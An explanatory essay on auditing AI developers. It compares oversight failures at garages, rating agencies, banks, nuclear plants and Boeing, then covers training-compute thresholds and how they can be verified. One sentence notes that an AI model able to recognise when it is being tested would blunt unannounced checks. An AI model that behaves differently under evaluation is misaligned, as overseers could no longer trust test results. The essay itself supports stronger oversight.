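In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28,001,355 vehicle tests from 11,423 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Leniency rose with each additional competitor up to the sixth, though by less each time. New garages, which had few regular customers, were especially lenient. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less to competition.

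The researchers did not decide where garages opened, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. Areas with many garages might simply have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues think this is very unlikely to explain the result, partly because competition had a larger effect on the cars whose results are easiest to manipulate. In a tailpipe test, for example, a mechanic can test a cleaner car instead of the customer's. Earlier studies of California, Mexico and New York estimated that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail an emissions test pass fraudulently.

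The New York results suggest that a flat fee does not protect an inspector's judgement if the customer can take other business elsewhere. They are also evidence against the idea that competition will improve inspection, because competition gives customers more of what they want, and these customers wanted to pass.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors once paid for these ratings, but the agencies later began charging the companies that issue the bonds, which benefit from high grades. Moody's made this change four years before its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P), according to a research summary by Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011). During those years, investors paid S&P and issuers paid Moody's, often for ratings of the same bond.

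Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. While investors still paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was confined to bonds for which S&P could expect higher fees and bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more need of a generous rating. A general change in S&P's methods would probably have affected other bonds too.

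Comparing the same bonds at two agencies rules out many other explanations, but it does not show which ratings were more accurate, since S&P could have been too harsh before 1974. More recent evidence also suggests that payment influences ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Strobl and Xia, who compared an issuer-paid agency with an investor-paid one and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

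Having investors pay for ratings can also create a conflict of interest, because an investor who already owns a bond has reason to want it rated highly. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, although the bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Taking payment away from the company under review can therefore replace one interested client with another. A pooled fund for AI audits could have the same problem, because its contributors may also prefer a certain result.

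### Bias without dishonesty

Gujarat's auditors must have known that they had not taken some of the readings they reported. A rating or an accountant's opinion leaves more room for honest error. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on how far people's judgement shifts towards the side they work for.

In one experiment, 139 auditors at a Big Four firm read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. Neither group had a real client or any money at stake. The participants also had unusual reasons to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen after its conviction and had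 signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

In another experiment, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents wrote down what they believed the company was worth. Only the experimenters would see this figure, and an agent earned $3 extra if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by eight professors of accounting and finance. The sellers' agents still gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

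The agents knew their role had influenced them, but not by how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the gradual form of this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

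Agents on a flat fee showed about as much bias as agents whose pay depended on the sale price or on the client's goodwill. The experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A third experiment paid every agent a flat $9 and again found a large gap between the two sides. Getting to know the client personally made no clear difference.

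This does not necessarily contradict the results from Gujarat, where a flat fee was part of a reform that worked. The laboratory agents were working for one side, whereas the Gujarat plants were not really the auditors' clients after the reform. The Gujarat auditors also had a measuring instrument and knew their work might be backchecked, which left less room for wishful thinking than valuing an unfamiliar company does. A fairer objection to the laboratory work is that the agents first had to act as advocates, which auditors are not supposed to do. The auditors in the first experiment did not have to advocate for anyone, and the effect there was a modest eight percentage points.

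### What carries over to AI

The findings on who chooses the inspector apply best to AI auditing, because they don't depend on what the inspector measures. A developer that picks its own evaluator can look for a lenient one, as drivers in New York do, and an evaluator that also sells consulting to developers is like a garage that hopes for repair work. Training more AI evaluators would add badly needed capacity, but if developers keep choosing among them, it could also make evaluators more lenient, particularly newcomers that need their first contracts.

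Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder in AI. The Gujarat study had 473 plants and several dozen audit firms. More firms wanted to take part than the study needed, and any of them could measure the smoke from a boiler. AI has only a handful of frontier developers, and an evaluator that specialises in biology cannot replace one that tests for deception. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for markets of this kind, which would save some of that effort but give auditor and client more time to grow close.

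Backchecks are the hardest part to transfer to AI. In Gujarat, a second team could return to the same outlet within two weeks, use the same equipment, and compare its reading with a legal limit. Some claims about AI can be checked in nearly the same way. If an evaluator reports a model's score on a fixed set of questions, another evaluator with access to the same version and settings can run the questions again. Somebody could also recalculate a figure for training compute from the developer's records.

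Even these checks need the developer's cooperation, and repeating a whole audit would be expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit costs roughly $1 million, so repeating one in five would add about $200,000 to the average cost of each. A frontier developer could afford that, but the repeat audits would also occupy scarce experts.

Unlike a smoke reading, a judgment that a model is safe to release depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out a dangerous ability, how they expect criminals to use the model, and how much risk they consider acceptable. Honest evaluators can disagree on all three. A backcheck can still catch some reports that are too mild. If one team reports that a model cannot help with a certain attack and another team gets it to help, the first team was wrong. But if both teams fail, a third might succeed, so their agreement is much weaker evidence of safety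 than two matching readings are of clean smoke.

Gujarat's bonus for accuracy could even do harm in AI auditing. It paid auditors for coming close to the backcheck, which made sense because both measured the same pollution. AI evaluators who earned more for matching a second team's opinion about risk would have a reason to guess that opinion and to leave out an unusual concern that might be right.

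Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their boilers more gently on those days, which is one reason the backchecks were unannounced. Unannounced checks would help less with an AI model that can recognise when it is being tested.

Backchecks can do less in AI, so more depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator. An evaluator's judgements are closer to the laboratory valuations than to a smoke reading, and in the laboratory even people who were paid more for accuracy favoured their client more than they realised. Independent evaluators alone would not make developers act. The year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about one in ten of the plants that went on to file audits, so their owners had good reason to care what an honest auditor would write.

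## Inspectors stationed inside banks, nuclear plants and Boeing

Gujarat's auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. Other overseers work on a company's premises all year, which gives them more time to find a breach but also to grow close to the people they oversee. Large US banks and nuclear plants have had government inspectors on site for decades, and Anthropic has cited bank examiners as a model for evaluators inside its own offices. At Boeing, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the company's own employees do much of the inspecting.

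### What bank examiners can see and order

Two federal agencies station examiners at the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks and some state-chartered banks. Regional Reserve Banks, such as the New York Fed, do most of its daily supervision.

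Examiners may ask for almost any record, and the bank must provide it. At a national bank they can also question officers under oath. In an ordinary week they meet managers and read the bank's internal risk reports.

If examiners find a weakness, their mildest formal response is to issue a "matter requiring attention", a request that the bank fix it. A "matter requiring immediate attention" is more urgent. The agencies also grade each bank, and a poor grade can limit its expansion. In serious cases they can order a bank to stop a practice, fine the bank or remove its officers. Senior officials have to agree before an examiner at the bank can take these stronger steps.

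The OCC is funded by fees it charges the banks it supervises. A bank that dislikes its supervisor can change its charter and pay fees to a different regulator. The public sees little of this supervision because the agencies keep most findings and all grades secret, partly to avoid starting a run on a weak bank.

### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why the New York Fed had failed to see the financial crisis coming. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, later reported that Beim could ask anyone anything, but that the results were to remain secret. He concluded that examiners deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their bosses, who watered down findings until everyone could agree on them. Officials had noticed risks building up before the crisis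 and met to discuss them, but the meetings did not end in decisions.

One supervisor told Beim that he "saw the capture set in" within three weeks of starting the job. Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Senior officers asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused. His report became public in 2011 only because a commission on the crisis released it along with hundreds of other documents.

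The New York Fed moves examiners every few years to try to prevent capture, but that is far too late if the supervisor's experience was typical.

Beim had recommended hiring outspoken experts, and Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years of experience in bank compliance, seemed to be one. She joined the New York Fed in October 2011 and worked inside the investment bank Goldman Sachs, where she secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts in 2014.

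Many of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, which Goldman disclosed to the examiners two days before it closed. For a fee, Goldman would hold some of Santander's shares in its Brazilian subsidiary and return them a few years later, which made Santander look better capitalised. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, called the deal "legal but shady", but the New York Fed's general counsel had warned him not to claim powers the Fed did not have. After the team questioned Goldman's executives, one examiner worried that pushing too hard would discourage the bank from disclosing such deals in future, even though Goldman was legally required to answer the Fed's questions.

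Segarra's own examination led to her dismissal. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance. In a 40-minute meeting, Silva pressed her to change this finding. She refused, but said her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted it. A week later, Silva fired her.

The New York Fed denied retaliation and said it had fired Segarra for poor performance. Goldman pointed to a section on conflicts of interest in its code of conduct, but two experts who had worked as examiners told ProPublica that the code fell short of the guidance. A judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit without ruling on the merits.

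The recordings are good evidence that an examiner can face pressure from her own managers even when the bank cannot dismiss her, though they come from one side of a dispute and some colleagues found Segarra abrasive. In the truthful-reporting inequality, V was Segarra's job, and her superiors rather than Goldman controlled p. The Federal Reserve Board later announced a review of whether examiners' views reached senior officials, according to ProPublica.

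### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Rising interest rates had cut the value of its long-term securities, and deposit insurance did not cover most of its deposits. The San Francisco Fed supervised the bank.

Federal Reserve staff who had not taken part in this supervision reviewed it and found that the examiners had seen many of the bank's problems (Federal Reserve, 2023). The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings to SVB since 2019, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review, examiners noted weaknesses in SVB's handling of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They also planned to lower SVB's rating for this risk, but the bank failed before they did.

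Staff told the reviewers that they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021 they warned SVB to expect a formal agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They were also stretched, because the banking industry's assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%.

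The people who checked the supervisors did no better. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board grade each Reserve Bank's supervision every year, and from 2018 to 2022 they rated San Francisco's "Strong" or "Effective". In 2022 they praised the team supervising SVB for its superior ability.

A second review, by the consulting firm Starling Advisory Group, disputes part of this account. Bowman (2026) presented its first results in *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, Starling found that staff knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the failure. Starling blamed a long-standing fear of acting without certainty. It rejected the 2023 review's explanation that looser rules and a change in policy after 2018 were partly to blame.

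Both reviews involved officials with a stake in the findings. Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, oversaw the first and favoured stricter rules. Michelle Bowman, who now holds the post, commissioned the second. *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she said the second review supported her own proposals. The reviews agree on the main point, that the supervisors had enough information to act and took too long, and the officials' interests make that agreement more convincing.

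SVB was not one of the giant banks where examiners have permanent offices, so its case is better evidence about supervisors' hesitation than about the effects of stationing examiners on site.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects US nuclear plants. Its inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the sites, according to the General Accounting Office's *Is It Working*. A trial of resident inspectors began in 1974, and after a study in 1977 the NRC began assigning them to 20 reactor sites.

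The NRC originally planned to station one inspector at each site. It recognised that a lone inspector could lose objectivity and soon required at least two at every operating site. It considered a colleague's presence the best protection against this.

The NRC employs the inspectors, and plants cover much of the cost through NRC fees that they cannot negotiate with the inspector. Each plant must provide office space, and the NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment. The federal access rule, which FindLaw reproduces, gives resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have identified themselves and met the security and radiation rules. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived.

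When the NRC was drafting its access rules, one commenter wanted plants to be able to examine inspectors' personal histories and security checks. Another wanted to limit inspectors' access to operations involving proprietary information. The NRC rejected both proposals. AI developers also worry about outsiders seeing their trade secrets, but so far most can refuse access.

Residents usually live near the plant, so they may meet its employees outside work. According to the NRC (2022), they must disclose existing relationships with plant staff, should avoid social activities that include staff, and may stay at one plant for at most seven years. Most seem to leave well before the limit. NRC figures show that in 2002 the median senior resident had spent about three years at their current site.

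A resident inspector who finds a serious problem reports it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can order the plant to shut down. The NRC also publishes its inspection reports, so people who live near a plant can read what the inspectors found.

These protections do not always work. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and drafted an order to shut it down by the end of the year. The NRC let the plant run until mid-February instead. In March 2002 workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The resident inspectors had seen signs of the acid leak in earlier years but had not recognised what they meant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the expense.

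At Davis-Besse, the resident inspectors failed to discover the problem and their superiors failed to act. No experiment has compared plants with and without resident inspectors, so the case for them rests more on the programme's design than on measured results.

### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA must certify that an aircraft's design is safe and that each finished aircraft matches the design. It delegates much of this work to a unit inside Boeing, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The unit's members legally represent the FAA, but Boeing employs and pays them, as View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* explains. The blog defends the arrangement by arguing that the FAA, with roughly 400 certification engineers, could never match the expertise of Boeing, which has at least 40,000 engineers.

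In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an 18-month investigation, in which the committee received an estimated 600,000 pages of records and held about two dozen official interviews. The report blames Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by an FAA that Boeing had captured.

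Some of Boeing's representatives knew about dangers and did not tell the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Several representatives learned of this test, but the committee found no evidence that the FAA did. In findings that AirInsight quotes, the committee says the arrangement "creates inherent conflicts of interest".

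The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and "potential" pressure covers a wide range of behaviour. Even so, such a high figure among people who were supposed to represent the government should have alarmed Boeing's managers two years before the first crash. According to Claims Journal (2020), the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure in June 2019 and March 2020, after both crashes.

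FAA managers also overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the House committee quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). One dispute was over how well the 737 MAX's rudder cables were protected against debris from a broken engine.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee replied that the rules were flawed if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months. Delegation was only one cause of the crashes. An FAA engineer given the same wrong assumptions about how quickly pilots would react might also have approved the design.

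### What changed after the crashes

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual members of a unit like Boeing's, and it assigns them advisers from its own staff. Members may contact the FAA directly, and a company that interferes with their work faces fines. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS.

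The Act did not change who employs the members, but it set up an expert panel. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder, but warned that it was still possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and who would be laid off first.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back one of the unit's tasks, issuing the airworthiness certificates that confirm a finished aircraft is safe to fly. It did so for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production defects. FAA officials tried to return the task to the unit in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that they had no objective criteria for this and had based their case for the 787 on three inspections. The plan stalled after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight in January 2024.

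The next attempt was more careful. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years, and from September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the two models in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) says findings about production quality were comparable in Boeing's weeks and its own. On July 20, 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing all certificates for both models, but FAA inspectors continued to monitor production.

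Alternating weeks give the FAA a useful comparison, but it is weaker than Gujarat's backchecks because Boeing and the FAA certified different aircraft. A similar number of findings does not prove that either side caught every defect. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its employees had a strong incentive to be strict during the trial. Repeat inspections of a random sample of aircraft, continued after the trial, would be a better test. But they would not cover the design approvals at issue in the MAX crashes, which involve more judgement.

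### Which features protected the inspectors' judgement?

| | Bank examiners | Nuclear resident inspectors | Boeing's certification unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Federal Reserve or OCC | NRC | Boeing |
| Right of entry | Banks must provide the information examiners request | Immediate access, equal to that of plant employees | Access as employees of the company |
| Rotation | Every few years, as a rule | At most seven years at one plant | No fixed limit |
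| Power to stop work | Senior officials can order a bank to stop a practice | The NRC can order a shutdown | The unit can withhold a certificate, and the FAA can take the task back |
| Publication | Most findings secret | Inspection reports public | Most findings internal |

Boeing's unit had the most direct power to stop work, because an airline cannot fly an aircraft that has no certificate. Its members were also the least protected. The company that wanted the certificate decided their pay and careers, which made that power hard to use. The 2020 law helps by punishing abuses that result from this conflict of interest, but a separate employer would remove the conflict itself.

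But it is not enough for the government to employ the inspectors. Goldman could not fire Segarra, but her superiors could, and managers at the FAA and the NRC gave way to companies on safety questions. Being able to appeal to someone outside the chain of command would have helped in all three cases. The Fed has taken a small step towards this since the second SVB review. According to The Tribune, examiners' unresolved concerns now go directly to senior officials every month.

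The inspectors had the legal access they needed. The bank examiners saw most of what they needed to see, and Boeing's representatives easily learned about the simulator test. The failures were mostly failures to report or to act, which more access would not have fixed. The exception was Davis-Besse, where the resident inspectors had access but misread the evidence.

The evidence for rotation is weak. It did not prevent deference at the New York Fed, and new teams take time to learn about a bank. When SVB's growth moved it to a new group of supervisors in 2021, they needed considerable time to make their first assessments, just as the bank was becoming more dangerous. The NRC's rule of two inspectors per site loses less knowledge than rotation does, but a colleague's support does not always protect an inspector. Segarra was fired even though, according to her and one other examiner who was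 present, her fellow specialists had agreed with her finding about Goldman.

Publication is probably the most neglected of these protections. Residents near a nuclear plant can compare an inspector's findings with the NRC's response, but SVB's depositors could not know that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings. Bank supervisors have a good reason for secrecy, since bad news can cause a run. AI developers have trade secrets and security weaknesses to protect but no depositors, so an evaluator working inside a developer could publish most conclusions without causing that kind of harm.

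## Reporting how much compute a model was trained with

Among the figures AI developers report, training compute is the most like Gujarat's smoke readings. It is a single number, and several laws set a fixed threshold for it, above which models face stricter rules.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives four reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas most tests of a model's abilities can't be run until the model exists. Outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, may be able to check the figure without seeing the developer's methods. And because compute is expensive, a threshold mostly spares small developers. The study does not represent the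 Commission's position, and its authors are not neutral on the subject. Lennart Heim had already argued for compute thresholds, and Jaime Sevilla works at Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute.

### Two ways to calculate it

The first method counts the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, it performs about two operations per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives

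training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For models that use only some of their parameters to process each token, the formula counts only those active parameters. It leaves out some operations that grow with the length of the texts, but these usually add little to the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%.

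The second method counts the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform in theory. Utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves. Utilisation is typically between 20% and 60% in language model training, because chips have to wait for data and for earlier calculations to finish.

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100.

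20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The first method would give the same total for a model with 500 billion parameters and 20.7 trillion training tokens. This total is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California and New York. It would still be between those thresholds if utilisation were 20%, which gives 3.1 × 10²⁵, or 60%, which gives 9.3 × 10²⁵.

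Suppose the developer then uses a further 70% as much compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Some of this compute adjusts the model's parameters, but much of it goes into generating the attempts. In the table, the adjustments are assumed to take one fifth of the reinforcement learning compute.

| What the developer counts | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
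|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Initial training and the adjustments made in reinforcement learning | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Initial training and all reinforcement learning | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

All three rows describe the same model, so the rule on what counts decides whether it is above 10²⁶.

### Who has to report what to whom

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the Commerce Department about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A cluster at that threshold would have about 100,000 H100s and would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. The order also called for US cloud providers to identify foreign customers who were training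 highly capable models.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made developers and cluster owners report every quarter. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule on his first day in office in January 2025, and the department never adopted it. So the US government lost the chance to compare a developer's figure for training compute with reports from the companies that owned the chips.

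The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers may have to do this before training starts, because they allocate their chips in advance. The notification includes the amount of training compute, to two significant digits, and how the developer estimated it.

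The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore estimate 9.5 × 10²⁴ in good faith and not notify anyone. The margin is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it makes the threshold less exact than it appears.

Developers must also document their compute. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice record their compute and energy use on a standard form, which they keep for at least ten years. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, can request the form. The code encourages developers to publish the information but does not require it.

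No auditor takes part in any of this. The developer calculates the compute, keeps the records and largely decides what the public sees. But the Commission can punish a false report. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. According to Mondaq, the requests concerned security, outside evaluations, monitoring, copyright and training data, so they give little indication of how hard the office would press a developer over a compute figure.

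California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's law expressly counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it would probably cover the model in the worked example. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In both states, the threshold mainly determines which developers the law covers. Developers do the calculation themselves, and reporting the result is not a central part of either law.

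### What the Commission counts

The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning, but the general rule suggests that all compute used for it should be included. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates, suggests the same. If a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and keeps the data private, it must count the compute used to generate all 100.

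Developers may leave out the compute used for safety tests, for failed experiments and for generating synthetic data that anyone can access. They may also leave out the training of reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total, even though much of the smaller model's ability may come from the larger one.

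Erben and colleagues recommended instead that developers not count the compute used to generate general-purpose synthetic data, because a developer can store the data and reuse it for other models, and an inspector can hardly tell which model produced it. They acknowledged that the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. They also warned that any definition gives developers a reason to design their training around it.

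Two honest auditors could therefore reach different totals for the same model. If a report listed initial training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data separately, readers could apply whichever rule they need and see what the developer left out.

### How a third party could check the figure

The easiest check is to ask the developer for both calculations and compare them. Erben and colleagues recommend this but note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They suggest that a gap of more than tenfold would be implausible. In the worked example, leaving reinforcement learning out of one calculation would lower its result by a factor of only 1.7, so the comparison would not expose the omission. A dishonest developer could also adjust both calculations until they agree.

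Cloud providers have better evidence because their records show how many chips a developer rented, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them, as is typical in large training runs. But the bills alone only set an upper limit on training compute. A developer billed for 20,000 chips over 90 days could have used any amount up to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total at 100% utilisation. Measurements of data traffic between the chips could narrow this range.

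Cloud records don't cover training in a developer's own data centres, and a developer can split a run among several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need help from other governments. If cloud providers had to identify their customers, as banks do, regulators would at least know who rents enough chips for a large run.

Cloud providers also have financial interests that could bias their reports. Google develops AI models and runs its own cloud, while Microsoft and Amazon own large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. In the truthful-reporting inequality, V is the developer's future spending on computing, which may be worth billions of dollars. Because a legal duty to hand over the records would be difficult to impose, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers ask their cloud providers for records as proof of compliance. This would be easier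 to arrange, but a developer that wanted to hide its true compute use could choose not to ask, or ask only the providers whose records supported its figure.

Chip purchases show how much compute a company could have used for training. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, enough to perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The announcement did not show how much of that capacity would go to training a single model, since the same chips can also answer users' questions. Sales records also omit rented and smuggled chips.

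Power use has a similar weakness. If each chip in the worked example draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling, the cluster needs 28 megawatts and uses about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. An electricity company's meter readings are hard for a developer to falsify, but they do not show how much of that energy went to training. Satellite images and energy data may be more useful for finding a large undeclared cluster.

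An auditor on site could read the training logs, which record how busy the chips were throughout a run. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and how a company divides its compute among projects. Unlike bills or meter readings, the logs could help an auditor separate reinforcement learning from the rest. But the auditor would see only the logs that the developer provides, and current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for two programs that share a chip. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so the full logs are unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead, which are easier to read but could hide a run.

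With today's technology, the best check would probably be to compare the logs with cloud bills and electricity records and look for chip hours missing from the logs. To pass with a false figure, a developer would have to deceive companies that keep their own records, or persuade them to help. Employees could also expose a false figure, and EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act.

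Researchers hope that records from the chips themselves will eventually be able to prove how much compute a developer used. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips log their own activity, inspectors regularly examine the logs, and governments track where chips are sold. Erben and colleagues think such a system could detect both false figures and undeclared training runs, but the technology is not ready, and it would need cooperation from governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and developers around the world. It would also miss training on chips without the logging feature, including those already sold. Brundage and colleagues likewise consider the top two of their four proposed assurance levels not yet feasible, including the highest, which is meant to rule out significant deception by the developer.

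### Epoch AI's estimates from outside

Epoch AI, a non-profit that OpenAI has paid to build a mathematics benchmark, publishes compute estimates for hundreds of models. It does not need developers' permission to publish, and they cannot redact its estimates. Its main limitation is its access to information about how models were trained. If a developer discloses a model's parameters and training tokens, Epoch AI can use the first formula. Otherwise it looks for reports about the chips and the length of training, or infers the compute from how well the model performs on benchmarks.

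Estimates of training compute are imprecise without the length of the training run and the chips' utilisation. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, but reportedly trained the model on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 35% utilisation for 95 days, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate. Large training runs usually last two to four months. An outsider who knew only the number and type of chips would have to allow for anything from 0.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (60 days at 20% utilisation) to 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (120 days at 60%). The low end of this range is below the EU threshold.

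Epoch AI's own error ranges are often wider. It aims for 90% confidence that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of its "confident" estimates, a factor of 10 of its "likely" estimates, and a factor of about 30 of its "speculative" estimates. Even a "confident" estimate of 6.2 × 10²⁵ would range from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.9 × 10²⁶, so it could not establish whether California's law applied. Outside estimates are good enough to follow trends and to notice a model that performs far too well for its reported compute, but they can rarely prove that a developer near a threshold gave a false figure.

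It is unclear whether anyone outside the developers has a reliable estimate of the compute used to train the leading closed models of 2026. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that only DeepSeek, among the companies building reasoning models, had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. An estimate for a model like OpenAI's Astra would have to start from guesses about the cluster, the length of training and the share of compute used for reinforcement learning, and would probably need one of Epoch AI's wider ranges.

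### Is compute becoming a worse guide to capability?

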